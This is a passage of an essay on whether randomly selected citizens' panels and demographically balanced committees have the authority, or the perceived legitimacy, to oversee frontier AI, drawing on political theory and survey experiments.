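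The panel could also publish its reasons, so that the woman wouldn't have to defer to it blindly. But if the reasons convince her, she is no longer relying on the panel's resemblance to the public, and the same reasons would have been just as good coming from a committee of professors. If they don't convince her, the argument still hasn't shown why resemblance should make her defer. Resemblance could help a little, though, because people who share her circumstances are more likely to have thought of the considerations that matter to her.

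Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French citizens' assemblies, thinks Lafont and Urbinati attack a claim that few people make. He asks who would ever declare, "You must obey me, because I am like you". He thinks a randomly selected assembly could get political authority only from the public's consent, which it would have to win by justifying its decisions. If he is right, advocates of panels don't have to show that resemblance to the population gives a panel authority, but they also can't use that resemblance as a substitute for consent.

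### Advising without deciding

Lafont and Urbinati would keep citizen panels and use them to inform the public. The panels would set out the range of views in society and the reasons behind each, so that people can follow the reasoning in light of their own values. Landa and Pevnick make a similar recommendation and list three uses for a panel's conclusions. A minority can use them to challenge majority opinion. Officials can learn what people want on subjects where public opinion has not yet settled, including much of AI policy. And when an informed panel and the general public both disagree with existing policy, this may be a sign that special interests have captured that policy.

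Landa and Pevnick object to binding panels mainly because members have power without having to answer for it, so perfect safeguards against bribery and lobbying would remove much of their worry. Lafont's objection would remain, because people outside the panel would still have to accept its conclusion without knowing whether they would share it.

Making a panel advisory doesn't fully solve either problem. If a government always did what its advisory panel recommended, the panel would in effect be deciding, and companies would have the same reasons to influence its members. Landa and Pevnick therefore think citizens should treat a panel's conclusion as important but fallible information. They even see a drawback in perfecting the panel's methods, because if the public stopped doubting its conclusions, companies would have more reason to corrupt the panel.

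Other theorists draw the opposite lesson from the weakness of advisory panels. Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin, in *A Randomly Selected Chamber*, accept Lafont's complaint that recommendations from a few participants outside the formal system lack democratic legitimacy. They propose bringing the participants into that system through a permanent second chamber, drawn by lot, alongside an elected one. This would give the panel a recognised place in the constitution, but citizens who were not selected still would not know which side they would have taken if they had been.

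Some AI researchers have gone further, proposing to simulate citizens' assemblies with language models and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. Instead of people deliberating, a model would estimate what a panel would conclude, and that conclusion would itself be an estimate of what the public would think. Revel and Pénigaud see value in tools that summarise people's opinions and reveal common ground, but they think it is dangerous to use them to make binding decisions.

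### Who has to be in the room

The third argument asks for less than a full mirror:

1. Under some conditions, people outside a group overlook or misunderstand its interests, even when they mean well.
2. Members of the group are more likely to notice those interests and to make others take them seriously.
3. A body should not decide matters that weigh heavily on a group if it is likely to overlook the group's interests.
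4. So, under those conditions, the body needs members from the group.

The argument concludes that a body needs the right people before it may decide, but not that having them is enough. An informal committee of call-centre workers, patients and teachers would include all the right people and still have no authority to ban an AI model. The argument also doesn't require members to be chosen by lottery or in proportion to each group's share of the population.

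Mansbridge gave four conditions under which the benefits of having representatives from a disadvantaged group outweigh the drawbacks. Two concern discussion. One is a history of mistrust, which can keep people in the group from speaking openly to representatives from the dominant group. The other is that the group's interests on an issue are "uncrystallized", meaning the issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken clear positions on it. Her example was Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993, who objected when the Senate was about to renew a patent on an emblem containing the Confederate flag. No candidate had campaigned on the subject, and the other senators had not seen a problem until Moseley-Braun raised it.

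Mansbridge's remaining conditions concern effects on the wider society. If a society has long treated a group as unfit to rule, seeing its members in office can change what people believe about their ability. And if a group has suffered discrimination, having its own members in government can lead the group to see the government as more legitimate. That gain in perceived legitimacy might be a good reason to include someone, but it doesn't show that the body would make better decisions or have a stronger right to make them.

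Newness is the condition that best fits frontier AI. A parent whose child talks to a chatbot every evening, or a translator whose clients now send her machine translations to correct, may have concerns that no party has a policy on. Elected politicians cannot have promised to represent a concern that nobody voiced during the campaign. A member with direct experience can raise it when it becomes relevant, even if the organisers didn't know to ask.

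Phillips built a broader case in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). Voters choose between parties that offer bundles of policies, so concerns outside the usual bundles get little attention, and people who share those concerns tend to pursue them more vigorously than sympathetic outsiders do. She also argued from justice. If nothing kept women or ethnic minorities out of politics, their numbers in office should differ from their numbers in the population only by chance. Suppose half of the qualified candidates for a 40-member committee are women, but only four of its members are women. Random selection would produce four or fewer women about once in 11 million draws. Something must be keeping women out, and the people who benefit from it should have to defend it.

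This last argument applies more widely than Mansbridge's because it doesn't depend on women having distinctive interests in the committee's work. However, it shows only that the selection was unfair, not that the committee has no right to decide. A fairly selected committee could also end up with few women if few women were qualified. The question would then be why so few women had the chance to qualify.

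### Which members of the group

Critics of presence often accuse it of essentialism, meaning that it treats a group's members as all alike. Mansbridge answered that her case rests on circumstances that can change, such as mistrust and the newness of an issue, rather than on anything permanent about a group. If translators had a strong union and parties had debated machine translation for ten years, the reasons for reserving a seat for a translator would be weaker. Phillips denied that women all agree with one another, and wanted presence to supplement the representation of ideas rather than replace it.

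Even when a group clearly needs a seat on a body, someone has to choose who fills it. Suzanne Dovi proposed preferring people who have strong mutual relationships with the worst-off parts of the group. A representative who feels connected to poor women, for example, would also need them to recognise her as one of their own and share her aims. By this standard, a former call-centre manager who now advises companies on automation would be a poor choice for a call-centre workers' seat, although she would satisfy a quota for experience in the industry. The test is hard to apply because somebody has to judge the relationships. If an AI developer did so, it could pick a likeable manager who has only a few friends among the workers.

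The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò doubts that the members of a marginalised group who are in the room are a good guide to the rest of the group. In his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he criticises the habit of deferring to them. People usually reach such rooms through education, contacts or money, so they tend to be among the more advantaged members of their group, and deferring to them can increase their influence without helping anyone else. He contrasts this with Flint, Michigan, where residents needed clean pipes more than praise for their perspective, and worked with scientists to prove that their lead-contaminated water was unsafe.

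Táíwò's argument is a serious problem for seats that go to prominent spokespeople, such as a charity head who attends every AI summit. A lottery reduces the problem because it can reach a call-centre worker who has never spoken at a conference, but people with flexible jobs and confidence in meetings are still more likely to accept the invitation and keep attending. A randomly selected worker also answers to no other worker, whereas a union can instruct its delegate and replace her if she ignores its members. The organisers must therefore choose between a more typical member of the group and one the group can control.

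### Authorisation and accountability

All three arguments leave the same two gaps, because the people a panel member resembles did not choose her and cannot hold her to account. Pitkin observed that people can hold someone to account for what she does but not for what she is. If a 60-year-old nurse on the panel votes carelessly, other nurses cannot remove her. And if resemblance alone made someone a representative, any 60-year-old nurse could claim to represent the others without asking them.

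The philosopher Philip Pettit has suggested that people could fill the first gap by authorising the lottery instead of its winners. *"Representation and Randomness," Part One* (2010), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, replied that most people have never authorised anything about their political system and never will. That may be so, but the objection also applies to elected parliaments, since most people never voted on the constitution that set theirs up. Landemore distinguishes an assembly's democratic character, which depends on equal access to its seats, from its legitimacy, which she bases on authorisation by a majority.

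A statute is the most ordinary way to give a panel the right to decide. An elected parliament could pass a law that creates a panel on frontier AI, defines its powers, sets its quotas and specifies who runs the draw. Voters who disliked the panel's decisions could then elect a parliament that would change or abolish it. The panel would have a real claim to be obeyed, but that claim would come from parliament, and an appointed agency created by the same procedure would have an equally good one. Resemblance would be a reason for parliament to choose a panel over an agency, but it would not give the panel its authority.

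Limiting the panel's powers can make its lack of accountability less dangerous. In *Lot and Democratic Representation*, Zakaras (2010) proposes a randomly selected chamber that would vote for or against elected lawmakers' bills but could not amend them. Landa and Pevnick describe a proposal by John McCormick for a randomly selected American body that could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during its one-year term. They object that politicians could get around a single veto by splitting a large bill into many small ones. A company facing a panel with one veto a year could do the same by releasing a model as a series of minor updates.

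Published reasons offer a weaker form of accountability. Journalists and rival experts could look for errors, and a court could check whether the panel had stayed within its mandate. Members would know that others would read their reasons, although nobody could vote them out. Frontier AI makes publication harder than usual. If a panel blocks a model that found a way into hospital computers, publishing the most convincing evidence for the decision could help criminals break in.

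Rotation limits how long any member can do damage and gives more people a turn. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation, and Mandate*, want lotteries to be combined with rapid rotation and a limited mandate, as they often were historically. Landa and Pevnick warn that members who stay for years have time to build profitable relationships with the companies they oversee, but members who leave after a few weeks depend on permanent staff to explain the subject, and the staff can delay decisions they dislike until a new panel arrives. The danger of short terms may be greater in AI than in most fields, because lay members would need so much explained to them and some of the people best able to explain it work for the developers.

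A referendum answers Lafont's objection most directly. Ireland's assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to national votes, so nobody had to defer to the members. A voter could read the assembly's reasons, reject them and have the same say as anyone who had served. Lafont and Urbinati themselves support a scheme in which citizens could initiate and ratify certain proposals, and a randomly selected panel would choose and amend the measures that go on the ballot. A country cannot hold a referendum on every new AI model, but it could vote on standing rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release, and leave a body to apply them to individual cases. A global assembly could not use this method, because no existing institution could put its proposals to a vote of the world's population.

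## How the make-up of committees and courts affects public acceptance

People may accept a body's decisions more readily when its members resemble the public, even if that resemblance gives it no right to decide. Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments about invented committees, usually of politicians, and most of these vary the number of women. A few are closer to AI oversight because they describe a panel of experts or give industry a say.

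### All-male committees

In *All Male Panels Erode Citizens’ Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O’Brien and Piscopo (2018) gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up newspaper article about a state legislative committee on sexual harassment policy. The committee's eight members were either all men or half men and half women, and they either raised or lowered the penalties for harassment. More than 1,800 people took part in two surveys and answered on a scale from one to four, according to Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate*.

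The researchers asked separately about the decision and the process. When the committee lowered the penalties for harassment, people viewed the decision more favorably if women had helped make it. When the committee raised the penalties, the number of women didn't affect people's view of the decision. Whichever way it decided, people thought the process was fairer if the committee was balanced. They also trusted the institution more and were more willing to go along with the result. A committee of eight men therefore earned less trust than a balanced one even when it raised the penalties.

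Both Democrats and Republicans preferred the balanced committee. When it lowered the penalties for sexual harassment, the presence of women improved men's opinion of the decision about twice as much as it improved women's. Clayton suggested that men had less settled views on the subject and so were easier to sway. In Entman (2018), *Americans have more faith in legislatures where women are equally represented*, 75 percent of the women rated sexual harassment a very serious problem, compared with 55 percent of the men.

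The researchers then gave other respondents a version about penalties for mistreating farm animals. Women's presence no longer affected opinions of the decision, but people still thought the balanced committee's process was fairer.

In a preliminary test with one woman and seven men, the benefit disappeared. Guaranteeing each group at least one seat may therefore do little for public acceptance if a group gets only a single member. But women are half the population, so one seat in eight is far below their share. The test doesn't show how people would react to one member from a group that makes up an eighth of the population.

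Age seems to have a similar effect. *When Elders Rule*, another US experiment on a state legislative committee, compared a committee of older people with one of mixed ages. People thought the mixed committee's process was fairer whatever it decided, and its younger members could make even a decision against young people's interests seem more legitimate. The mix of ages improved young people's opinions more than older people's, and Democrats' more than Republicans'.

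Critics of quotas argue that people will doubt the qualifications of anyone who gets a seat through one. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, who also ran the harassment study, tested this with more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies. In *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, they compared all-male local councils with balanced ones, some of them balanced through a quota. People strongly preferred balance even when a quota had produced it. That is mildly encouraging for organisers who use quotas to fill an oversight body, although voters had still elected the councillors.

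### A backlash that didn't appear

Kao, Lust and colleagues (2023), in *Female Representation and Legitimacy*, predicted the opposite result, a backlash, in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, where people are much more likely than Americans to say that men make better political leaders. They expected people to think less of a committee and its decisions because women had gained a visible place in a role that men used to dominate.

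Between November 2021 and March 2022, the team telephoned 4,754 people and presented them with an extract from a mock radio show about a legislative committee. The committee was either all male or gender-balanced, and it decided either for or against tougher penalties for domestic violence.

There was no sign of a backlash. Balance improved people's opinion of the process by 0.13 standard deviations and their opinion of the decision by 0.07, both small effects. It had no clear effect on whether they expected the general public to accept the decision. The committee's decision mattered far more than its balance. A decision in favour of tougher penalties improved opinions of the process about four times as much as balance did, and opinions of the decision about 8.5 times as much.

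People may have given polite answers, especially over the telephone, though the researchers doubted that this explained the results because respondents were willing to express sexist views when asked directly. A better reason for caution is that only about one in five Jordanians, one in four Moroccans and one in three Tunisians opposed tougher penalties. Women on a committee might provoke more hostility if they gave other women something that many people opposed.

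### Committees with a majority of women

Reidinger, Leemann and Slapin (2024), in *Descriptive Representation and Voter Evaluations of Decision-making Bodies*, tested something similar in the United Kingdom. They chose three policies that affect women more than men and on which women disagree: a waiting period before an abortion, more state support for childcare, and sick leave for women on their period. About 42 percent of the women surveyed opposed the sick leave.

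More than 10,000 people gave their opinions of the policies, then read about a parliamentary committee and its decision. The committee had mostly men, equal numbers of men and women, or mostly women. The table shows how much fairer, in points on a ten-point scale, people rated the process when the committee was balanced or mostly female than when a mostly male committee made the same decision.

| Decision | Equal numbers | Mostly women |
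|---|---|---|
| Introduce an abortion waiting period | +1.08 | +1.02 |
| Reject an abortion waiting period | +0.85 | +0.81 |
| Expand childcare | +0.38 | No change |
| Reject more childcare | +0.65 | Higher |
| Introduce menstrual leave | +0.55 | −0.41 |
| Reject menstrual leave | +1.16 | +1.25 |

Committees with equal numbers of men and women helped in every case. Committees with a majority of women helped just as much on abortion, but they hurt when they granted menstrual leave, which respondents were more likely than not to see as benefiting only a few people. Most of this harm came from the reactions of people who already opposed the leave. Their fairness rating fell by 0.94 points, while the small fall among supporters could have been due to chance. Male and female respondents reacted in much the same way once the researchers accounted for their earlier opinions.

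Having a majority of women on a committee made some unwelcome decisions easier to accept. People agreed with a refusal of menstrual leave 0.40 points more when it came from a mostly female committee than from a mostly male one. Their own positions on the policy did not change.

These results suggest a risk in giving extra seats to the people a decision affects most. Suppose call-centre workers held most of the seats on a panel that decided whether AI companies should compensate them. If the public reacted as it did to menstrual leave, a vote for compensation would look self-serving to people who opposed it, while a vote against would look unusually credible. A proportional panel would avoid much of this problem, but it would probably include no call-centre workers.

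### Panels of experts

The experiment that most resembles international AI oversight is about refugees. In August 2019, Chow and Han (2022), in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, asked 2,557 American adults to imagine a surge of refugees at the southern US border. In the scenario, human rights groups accused the US government of delaying transfers, and there were scattered reports of abuse in overcrowded detention centres in Mexico. The UN refugee agency sent eight experts to investigate.

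Respondents saw photographs of one of four teams. The team then reported either that it had found no evidence of mistreatment and was satisfied with how the transfers were going, or that it had found substantial evidence and was dissatisfied. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each favourable answer, averaged over the two reports.

| Team | Process was fair | Team can be trusted | Good outcome for refugees | Good outcome for Americans |
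|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 38.9 | 42.5 | 54.7 | 52.0 |
| Men of mixed race | 41.9 | 49.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| White men and women | 41.5 | 45.8 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Men and women of mixed race | 52.4 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 |

Mixing only race or only sex did little. Perceived fairness rose by 3.0 and 2.6 percentage points respectively, and either gain could have been due to chance. Mixing both raised it by 13.5 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Chow and Han think people saw a team as less inclusive and less impartial if it lacked either kind of diversity. If so, an AI panel with equal numbers of men and women, all of one race, might win little extra confidence.

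The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,901 people in October 2021, after a change of president. The fully mixed team again did better on fairness, trust and the outcome for refugees, though not on the outcome for Americans. Some respondents saw country labels on the photographs, half of them European and half Latin American, but the labels made little difference. People therefore seem to have reacted to race and sex rather than to guesses about nationality. This experiment can't show whether the nationality rules of the UN's scientific panel on AI would help by themselves.

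The 2019 results also depended on what the team reported. When the team criticised the United States, people were not clearly more likely to think the outcome was good if the team was fully mixed. When it found nothing wrong, agreement that the outcome was good for Americans was 13.1 points higher with the mixed team, and agreement that it was good for refugees was 7.7 points higher. Respondents liked the report that found nothing wrong less on average, so Chow and Han conclude that diversity makes an undesirable report easier to accept.

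That average combines sharply different results by party. Diversity clearly improved opinions of the team among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans. Of the Republicans who read that nothing was wrong, 65 percent thought the agency was fair, so many of them presumably welcomed the report. Of the Democrats who read the critical report, 58 percent thought the agency was fair. The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence about people on the losing side of a decision than one that first asks each person what outcome they want.

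Chow and Han limited their claims to subjects that people associate with diversity, such as immigration, and excluded military and security matters. AI oversight includes both kinds of subject. It has to consider whether a hiring system treats ethnic groups fairly, which is close to the subjects their claims cover, and whether a model could help someone break into a power grid, which is close to those they excluded.

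In *The Legitimacy of Representation*, Arnesen and Peters (2018) used a survey experiment in Norway to test how decision-makers' expertise, who they were, and what they decided affected people's willingness to accept a decision. People were more willing to accept decisions made by a group of people like themselves, and by people chosen for their expertise. Resemblance also reduced the effect of an unfavourable decision on acceptance. When asked directly how much resemblance mattered, traditionally disadvantaged groups tended to value it more than others did.

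An AI oversight body could therefore try to combine the two, for instance by choosing experts from varied backgrounds. But educational requirements like those of the EU's scientific panel make members less like the public. This may matter because *Where you sit is where you stand* found that people judge democratic quality partly by whether politicians share their level of education. It found only limited evidence that people care whether the mix of education levels in a body matches that of society.

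A panel of 40 that mirrors a whole country might have only two or three members who share a given person's sex, age group and education. That person might have more confidence in a panel made up entirely of similar people. A mirrored panel gives everyone some members they can identify with, but the Norwegian finding about people "like them" doesn't show that a few such members are enough to gain their confidence.

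### Seats for industry

Many bodies choose members to represent organisations. Rasmussen and Reher, in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, studied how the balance between such organisations affects perceived legitimacy. In a 2019 conjoint survey, about 3,000 people in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany read about parliamentary hearings on tax cuts for producers of hybrid cars and on limits to sugar in drinks. In different versions, parliament had invited equal numbers of business groups and environmental or consumer groups, more of one kind than the other, or neither kind.

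Respondents rated the legitimacy of the process on a five-point scale. Compared with inviting equal numbers of business groups and environmental or consumer groups, inviting a majority of business groups lowered the rating by 0.49 points, and inviting a majority of environmental or consumer groups lowered it by 0.33. Inviting neither kind of group lowered it by 0.95. People therefore did not want business excluded, but they objected more to a business majority than to a majority of environmental or consumer groups.

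Respondents' beliefs about the groups explained much of the difference. Most thought business groups were richer and less representative of society than groups on the other side. People who thought the two were about equally rich and representative saw little difference between a hearing dominated by business and one dominated by the other side.

When business groups dominated a hearing, people thought the process less legitimate than one with equal numbers from each side, even if parliament then sided with the consumer groups. If parliament sided only with business, the business majority reduced perceived legitimacy slightly more than usual.

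Respondents who strongly favoured the result also gave ratings about 0.65 points (4 × 0.162) higher than those who strongly opposed it. This difference was larger than the penalty for a business majority but smaller than the penalty for consulting neither side. Procedure seems to have had a larger effect here than in the Swedish experiments of Esaiasson and colleagues, probably because Rasmussen and Reher asked about the process rather than about accepting the decision.

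Rasmussen and Reher also describe studies closer to technology regulation. Beyers and Arras found that people consider an EU regulatory agency that consults only business no more legitimate than one that consults neither business nor consumers. In laboratory experiments by Terwel and colleagues about an advisory body on carbon capture, students were less willing to accept decisions when only industry or only environmental organisations had a voice. Which of the two had a voice made no significant difference.

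If people react to AI in the same way, they would be less accepting of a committee on frontier models with six developers and two consumer groups than of one with four of each. The difference might be larger than in these hearings, because committee members can vote while witnesses only give evidence. An organiser would also have to decide which groups should balance the developers. A charity that warns of human extinction and a trade union worried about jobs are both outside the industry, but they may want different rules.

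### Courts

Most of the studies of committees found that balance helped, or at least did no harm, across the groups they compared. Race in the US courts appears to be an exception. According to Chow and Han, Nancy Scherer and Brett Curry's *Does Descriptive Race Representation Enhance Institutional Legitimacy?* (2010) found that having more Black judges raised the courts' legitimacy among African Americans and lowered it among white Americans.

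When groups react in opposite ways like this, the overall effect depends on the size of each group. Suppose 13 percent of a country's people are Black and 60 percent are white. If confidence in the courts rose by ten percentage points among Black people, a fall of just over two points among white people would cancel out the gain in the national average. The change might still be worthwhile if Black people had started with much less confidence and had good reasons for it. But if the people running the courts looked only at the national average, they could wrongly conclude that the courts' make-up didn't matter to anyone.

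### A sign of fairness or a forecast

People may treat a mixed body as a sign that the process was fair, because more than one kind of person had a chance to speak. Or they may use its membership to predict its decisions, and have more confidence in it if they expect its members to favour their side. In most of these experiments, respondents already knew the decision when they answered, so they did not need to predict it. But they could still use the membership to guess whom the decision served and what the body would do next.

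The results on process mostly support the fairness explanation. A forecast can't easily explain why Americans preferred a balanced committee on farm animals, since few people expect men and women to have opposing interests there. Kao and colleagues found that balance had a similar effect in Jordan when the subject was littering. A forecast also can't explain why an all-male committee lost trust after giving women stronger protection, because by then people knew its decision.

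Opinions of the decision itself fit the forecast explanation better. The presence of women improved Americans' opinion of weaker harassment penalties but not of changes to the law on farm animals. Respondents may have reasoned that a decision couldn't be very bad for women if four women took part in it, and men relied on this clue more because their own views were less certain. The split over Black judges also fits if people of each race expected judges of their own race to treat them better, but it could equally reflect a preference for one's own race.

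The British results suggest that people use both kinds of reasoning. On abortion, a mostly female committee scored almost the same as a balanced one, though it should have scored lower if fairness only meant equal numbers. Respondents seem to have cared whether members had relevant experience and whether they were giving their own group a benefit. When a mostly female committee granted menstrual leave, opponents could attribute the decision to its membership.

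People who predict a body's decisions from its make-up may often be wrong. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* compared the rulings of male and female judges in 13 areas of US law and found consistent differences in only one, sex discrimination. In those cases, a male judge was about 10 percentage points less likely than a female judge to rule for the person alleging discrimination. Male judges were also more likely to rule for that person when a woman sat on the panel with them.

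On most questions about frontier AI, the public has even less reason to predict a body's decisions from its membership. Few people could say whether women or men would gain from releasing a more capable model. A balanced membership would then work mainly as a sign of fairness, and would probably raise confidence modestly across much of the public. Predictions based on membership would matter more where a decision has obvious winners, such as whether companies may replace a particular group of workers. Including members of that group could raise confidence among the workers and lower it among people who want a cheaper service.

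### Cover for bad decisions

If balance makes people more willing to accept an unpopular decision, it can also make them more willing to accept a bad one. Pacific Standard reported that Clayton and colleagues called their finding about weaker harassment penalties "deeply troubling" because politicians who wanted to reduce women's rights could recruit a few like-minded women to help them. They also thought the finding showed the importance of inclusion, provided the members deliberated in good faith.

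The refugee experiment shows a similar danger. When the team reported no mistreatment, 35.7 percent of respondents thought the process was fair if the team was all white men, compared with 52.5 percent if it was fully mixed. This was the largest gain in perceived fairness in the experiment, and it occurred when the report cleared the government. Respondents could not know whether the report was true. If it was false, the team's diversity would have made a failed investigation more convincing.

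This protection has limits. Even with the fully mixed team, nearly half of the respondents did not call the process fair. In Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, the content of the decision mattered several times as much as the committee's balance. Having one woman among eight members did not help the American committee, so anyone who wants this protection may have to give up a substantial number of seats. The difference between men and women on sexual harassment also suggests that people with firm opinions are harder to sway.

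People also have some reason to be reassured by a mixed body. Male judges ruled differently when they sat with a woman, which shows that one member's presence can affect how the others decide. If a balanced court rejects a sex discrimination claim, it has probably tested the argument against the claim harder than an all-male court would have. The same may be true of an AI governance panel whose members come from different backgrounds and are free to disagree.

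A hand-picked panel may lack that freedom. If all eight men on a panel favoured releasing a model, and the company replaced four of them with women who also favoured it, these experiments suggest that the public would think the process fairer, even though the model would be no safer. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would make this trick harder to repeat, because outsiders could see whether the new members ever disagreed with the company.

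## How the make-up of randomly selected panels affects public acceptance

The experiments on committees varied the members but not the kind of body. Unlike members of a parliament, members of a citizen panel are lay people chosen by lottery, and they hear evidence before they recommend anything. Any of these differences might make people more willing to accept a decision, even if the panel matched the population badly. Researchers therefore have to compare panels with each other, as well as with parliament, to find out what matching the population adds.

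Germann's Irish experiment compared decisions made with and without a citizen panel, and a representative panel with biased ones. In all six versions, parliament decided against the respondent's wishes on a basic income. In five of them, a citizen panel had first recommended the same decision. Four of these panels were biased, with too many graduates or too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent, by either 5 or 20 percentage points. For example, 23 percent of Irish adults had a degree, compared with 28 percent of one panel and 43 percent of another.

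### The effect of a panel and the effect of a match

Respondents answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10, which Germann converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.17 is 1.7 points out of ten. When parliament acted alone, the average rating was 0.35 for the fairness of the process and 0.38 for acceptance of the decision. The table shows how much each panel changed these averages, and how far each biased panel fell short of the closely matched one.

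| Panel | Fairness, compared with parliament alone | Acceptance, compared with parliament alone | Fairness, compared with the matched panel | Acceptance, compared with the matched panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely matched | +0.17 | +0.17 | | |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 5 points too many on the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
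| 20 points too many on the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

A gain of 0.17 is about 60 percent of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. The two gains of 0.05 could be due to chance, and so could the tiny drops for the panel that over-represented the other side by 20 points.

The last two columns give the effect of mirroring, and all eight differences in them are statistically significant. The remaining effect comes from having a panel at all, and its size depends on how poorly the panel matches the public. About half of the gain in fairness remained when the panel had 5 points too many graduates. When it had 20 points too many people from the other side, the gain disappeared, and the losing side considered the process no fairer for having a lottery, lay members and days of evidence.

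Quadrupling the surplus of panel members who disagreed with the respondent reduced acceptance further, while quadrupling the surplus of graduates did not clearly do so. The large bias in opinion also reduced acceptance significantly more than the equally large bias in education. Respondents could easily blame a recommendation they disliked on the panel's initial leaning. A panel on AI could have nearly as large a bias in opinion if people who were very worried about AI volunteered twice as often as everyone else.

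### What the experiment may overstate

These figures probably reflect more than the effect of resemblance. Respondents first read that a citizens' assembly consists of people "randomly selected to mirror the Irish electorate". They then read that each biased panel had suffered "problems with recruitment", while the matched one had not. A biased panel therefore looked badly run and fell short of what respondents had been told to expect. The idea that people were punishing incompetence fits the results for graduates, where the size of the bias hardly mattered, but it fits the results for opinion less well.

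A gap of 5 percentage points can arise by chance. On a panel of 40 it amounts to two people, and even if everyone selected agreed to serve, a lottery would usually miss a large group's share by at least that much. Respondents might have been more forgiving if they had known this.

Every description of a panel in the experiment included how well it matched, so the experiment could not show whether people assume that a lottery produces a match. In earlier experiments, respondents read that members were randomly selected but not how close the match was. Germann collected eight estimates from four earlier papers, and the average gain from such a panel was 0.14, not far below the 0.17 for his matched panel. People seem to assume that a panel matches until they hear otherwise, but the comparison is rough because the eight estimates range from 0.08 to 0.31 and some include people who got the decision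 they wanted.

A matched panel improved ratings of the process more among supporters of the basic income, who read that parliament had rejected it, than among opponents, who read that parliament had introduced it. Compared with having no panel, supporters rated the process 0.25 higher and opponents 0.08 higher. The panel did not clearly make opponents more willing to accept the decision. Germann suggests that supporters may feel less well represented by parliament in general.

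Subtracting his estimates for each side shows that a bias of 5 points lowered fairness ratings by 0.13 or 0.14 among supporters and only 0.01 to 0.03 among opponents, although he describes the effect as comparable because ratings fell on both sides. These figures are rough because they come from half-sized groups. If the pattern held for AI, a well-matched panel would do more to reconcile people who wanted a new restriction and didn't get it than people who got one they opposed. An experiment on one welfare policy can't establish that, but whether it holds matters to anyone planning a panel that might block a popular model.

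Germann's respondents were also unusually engaged in politics. Five percent said they had not voted in the 2020 general election, compared with 37 percent of the population. Random assignment makes the comparisons within the sample fair, but less engaged people might care less about who sits on a panel.

### People like me

People outside a panel may support it because they see its members as people like themselves. Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020), in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, tested this idea in Northern Ireland. A broadly representative group of 49 people met in Belfast for a day in March 2019 to discuss whether Northern Ireland should leave the United Kingdom to join a united Ireland, and what forms a change could take. The researchers then described the event to a representative sample of the public.

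The researchers expected people to see panels as more legitimate if they felt similar to the members and unlike politicians. They also expected people to care most about similarity on traits relevant to the subject, as sex might be for abortion or age for pensions. The survey supported these expectations. In the blog post *How minipublics can help democracy*, Van Dijk, Pow and Marien wrote that seeing members as people like oneself "evokes support" for a panel and its outcomes.

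"Evokes" is too strong a word, because the survey measured how similar people felt to the members but did not vary that feeling at random. People who already liked the idea of a panel may have been readier to see themselves in it. "Like me" can also mean several things. A woman of 30 might feel that a panel of retired men was like her because none of them was a politician. In that case, the feeling would explain why people prefer a panel to parliament, but not why they prefer one that matches the population.

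Pow and colleagues are replying to Lafont, who says that people outside a panel can only defer to it blindly because they have no control over it. They answer that each person decides how attached she feels to the members, which they count as a form of control. But this gives her control only over her own feelings, not over the panel's decision. A company could produce the same attachment by hand-picking a likeable panel. The argument therefore helps to explain perceived legitimacy but doesn't establish that a panel has the right to decide.

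Germann found no clear difference between how graduates and other people reacted to panels with too many graduates. If people mainly wanted members like themselves, graduates should have minded less. Both groups seem to have wanted panels that fairly matched the population, even when a biased panel would have given one of them more seats.

### Tests on real assemblies

In 2022 Luxembourg's government convened a climate assembly of 60 people, and researchers ran an experiment with 2,250 residents while the assembly was still meeting. All respondents read that a lottery had chosen the members. Most then read one true fact about how the assembly compared with the population, while a control group read none. Each row of the table shows one of these facts.

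| Characteristic | Members | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Has a master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Has at most an upper secondary education | 36% | 46% |
| Has only Luxembourg nationality | 53% | 53% |
| Finds politics very interesting | 43% | 24% |
| Is satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Puts the environment before jobs and growth | 77% | About half |

Respondents then rated how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one, from 0 to 10. The control group averaged 6.2. None of the six facts changed the average by more than chance could explain, although several of the differences were about as large as the biggest ones in the Irish experiment. With around 300 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a change of 0.6 points if answers varied as much as they do in similar surveys. On the same scale, Germann's biased panels scored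 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than his matched one.

Several things could explain why the two studies differ. The people in Luxembourg had not lost anything yet, because the assembly had not made its recommendations, and nobody told them that a gap was a problem. Many had also heard of the assembly before and had an opinion of it, so one statistic was less likely to change their minds. The Irish experiment is a better guide to how disappointed people react when someone presents a mismatch as a failure, and the Luxembourg one to how the public reacts to a plain fact about a real panel.

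The facts did affect some people, depending on their opinion of such assemblies in an earlier survey. Among those who had not been willing to accept an assembly's results, learning that the share of nationals was exactly right raised the average from 5.9 to 6.4. Those who had been willing became less so when they learned that the assembly had too few people with little education, too many supporters of the government, or too many people who put the environment first. Four of the 12 comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so these results are probably not all due to chance, but they need to be replicated.

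Highly educated respondents reacted most strongly to the shortage of less educated members, which lowered their willingness to accept the recommendations by 0.94 points. This suggests that people use how well a panel matches the population to judge whether the organisers were fair to everyone, rather than simply looking for members who resemble them.

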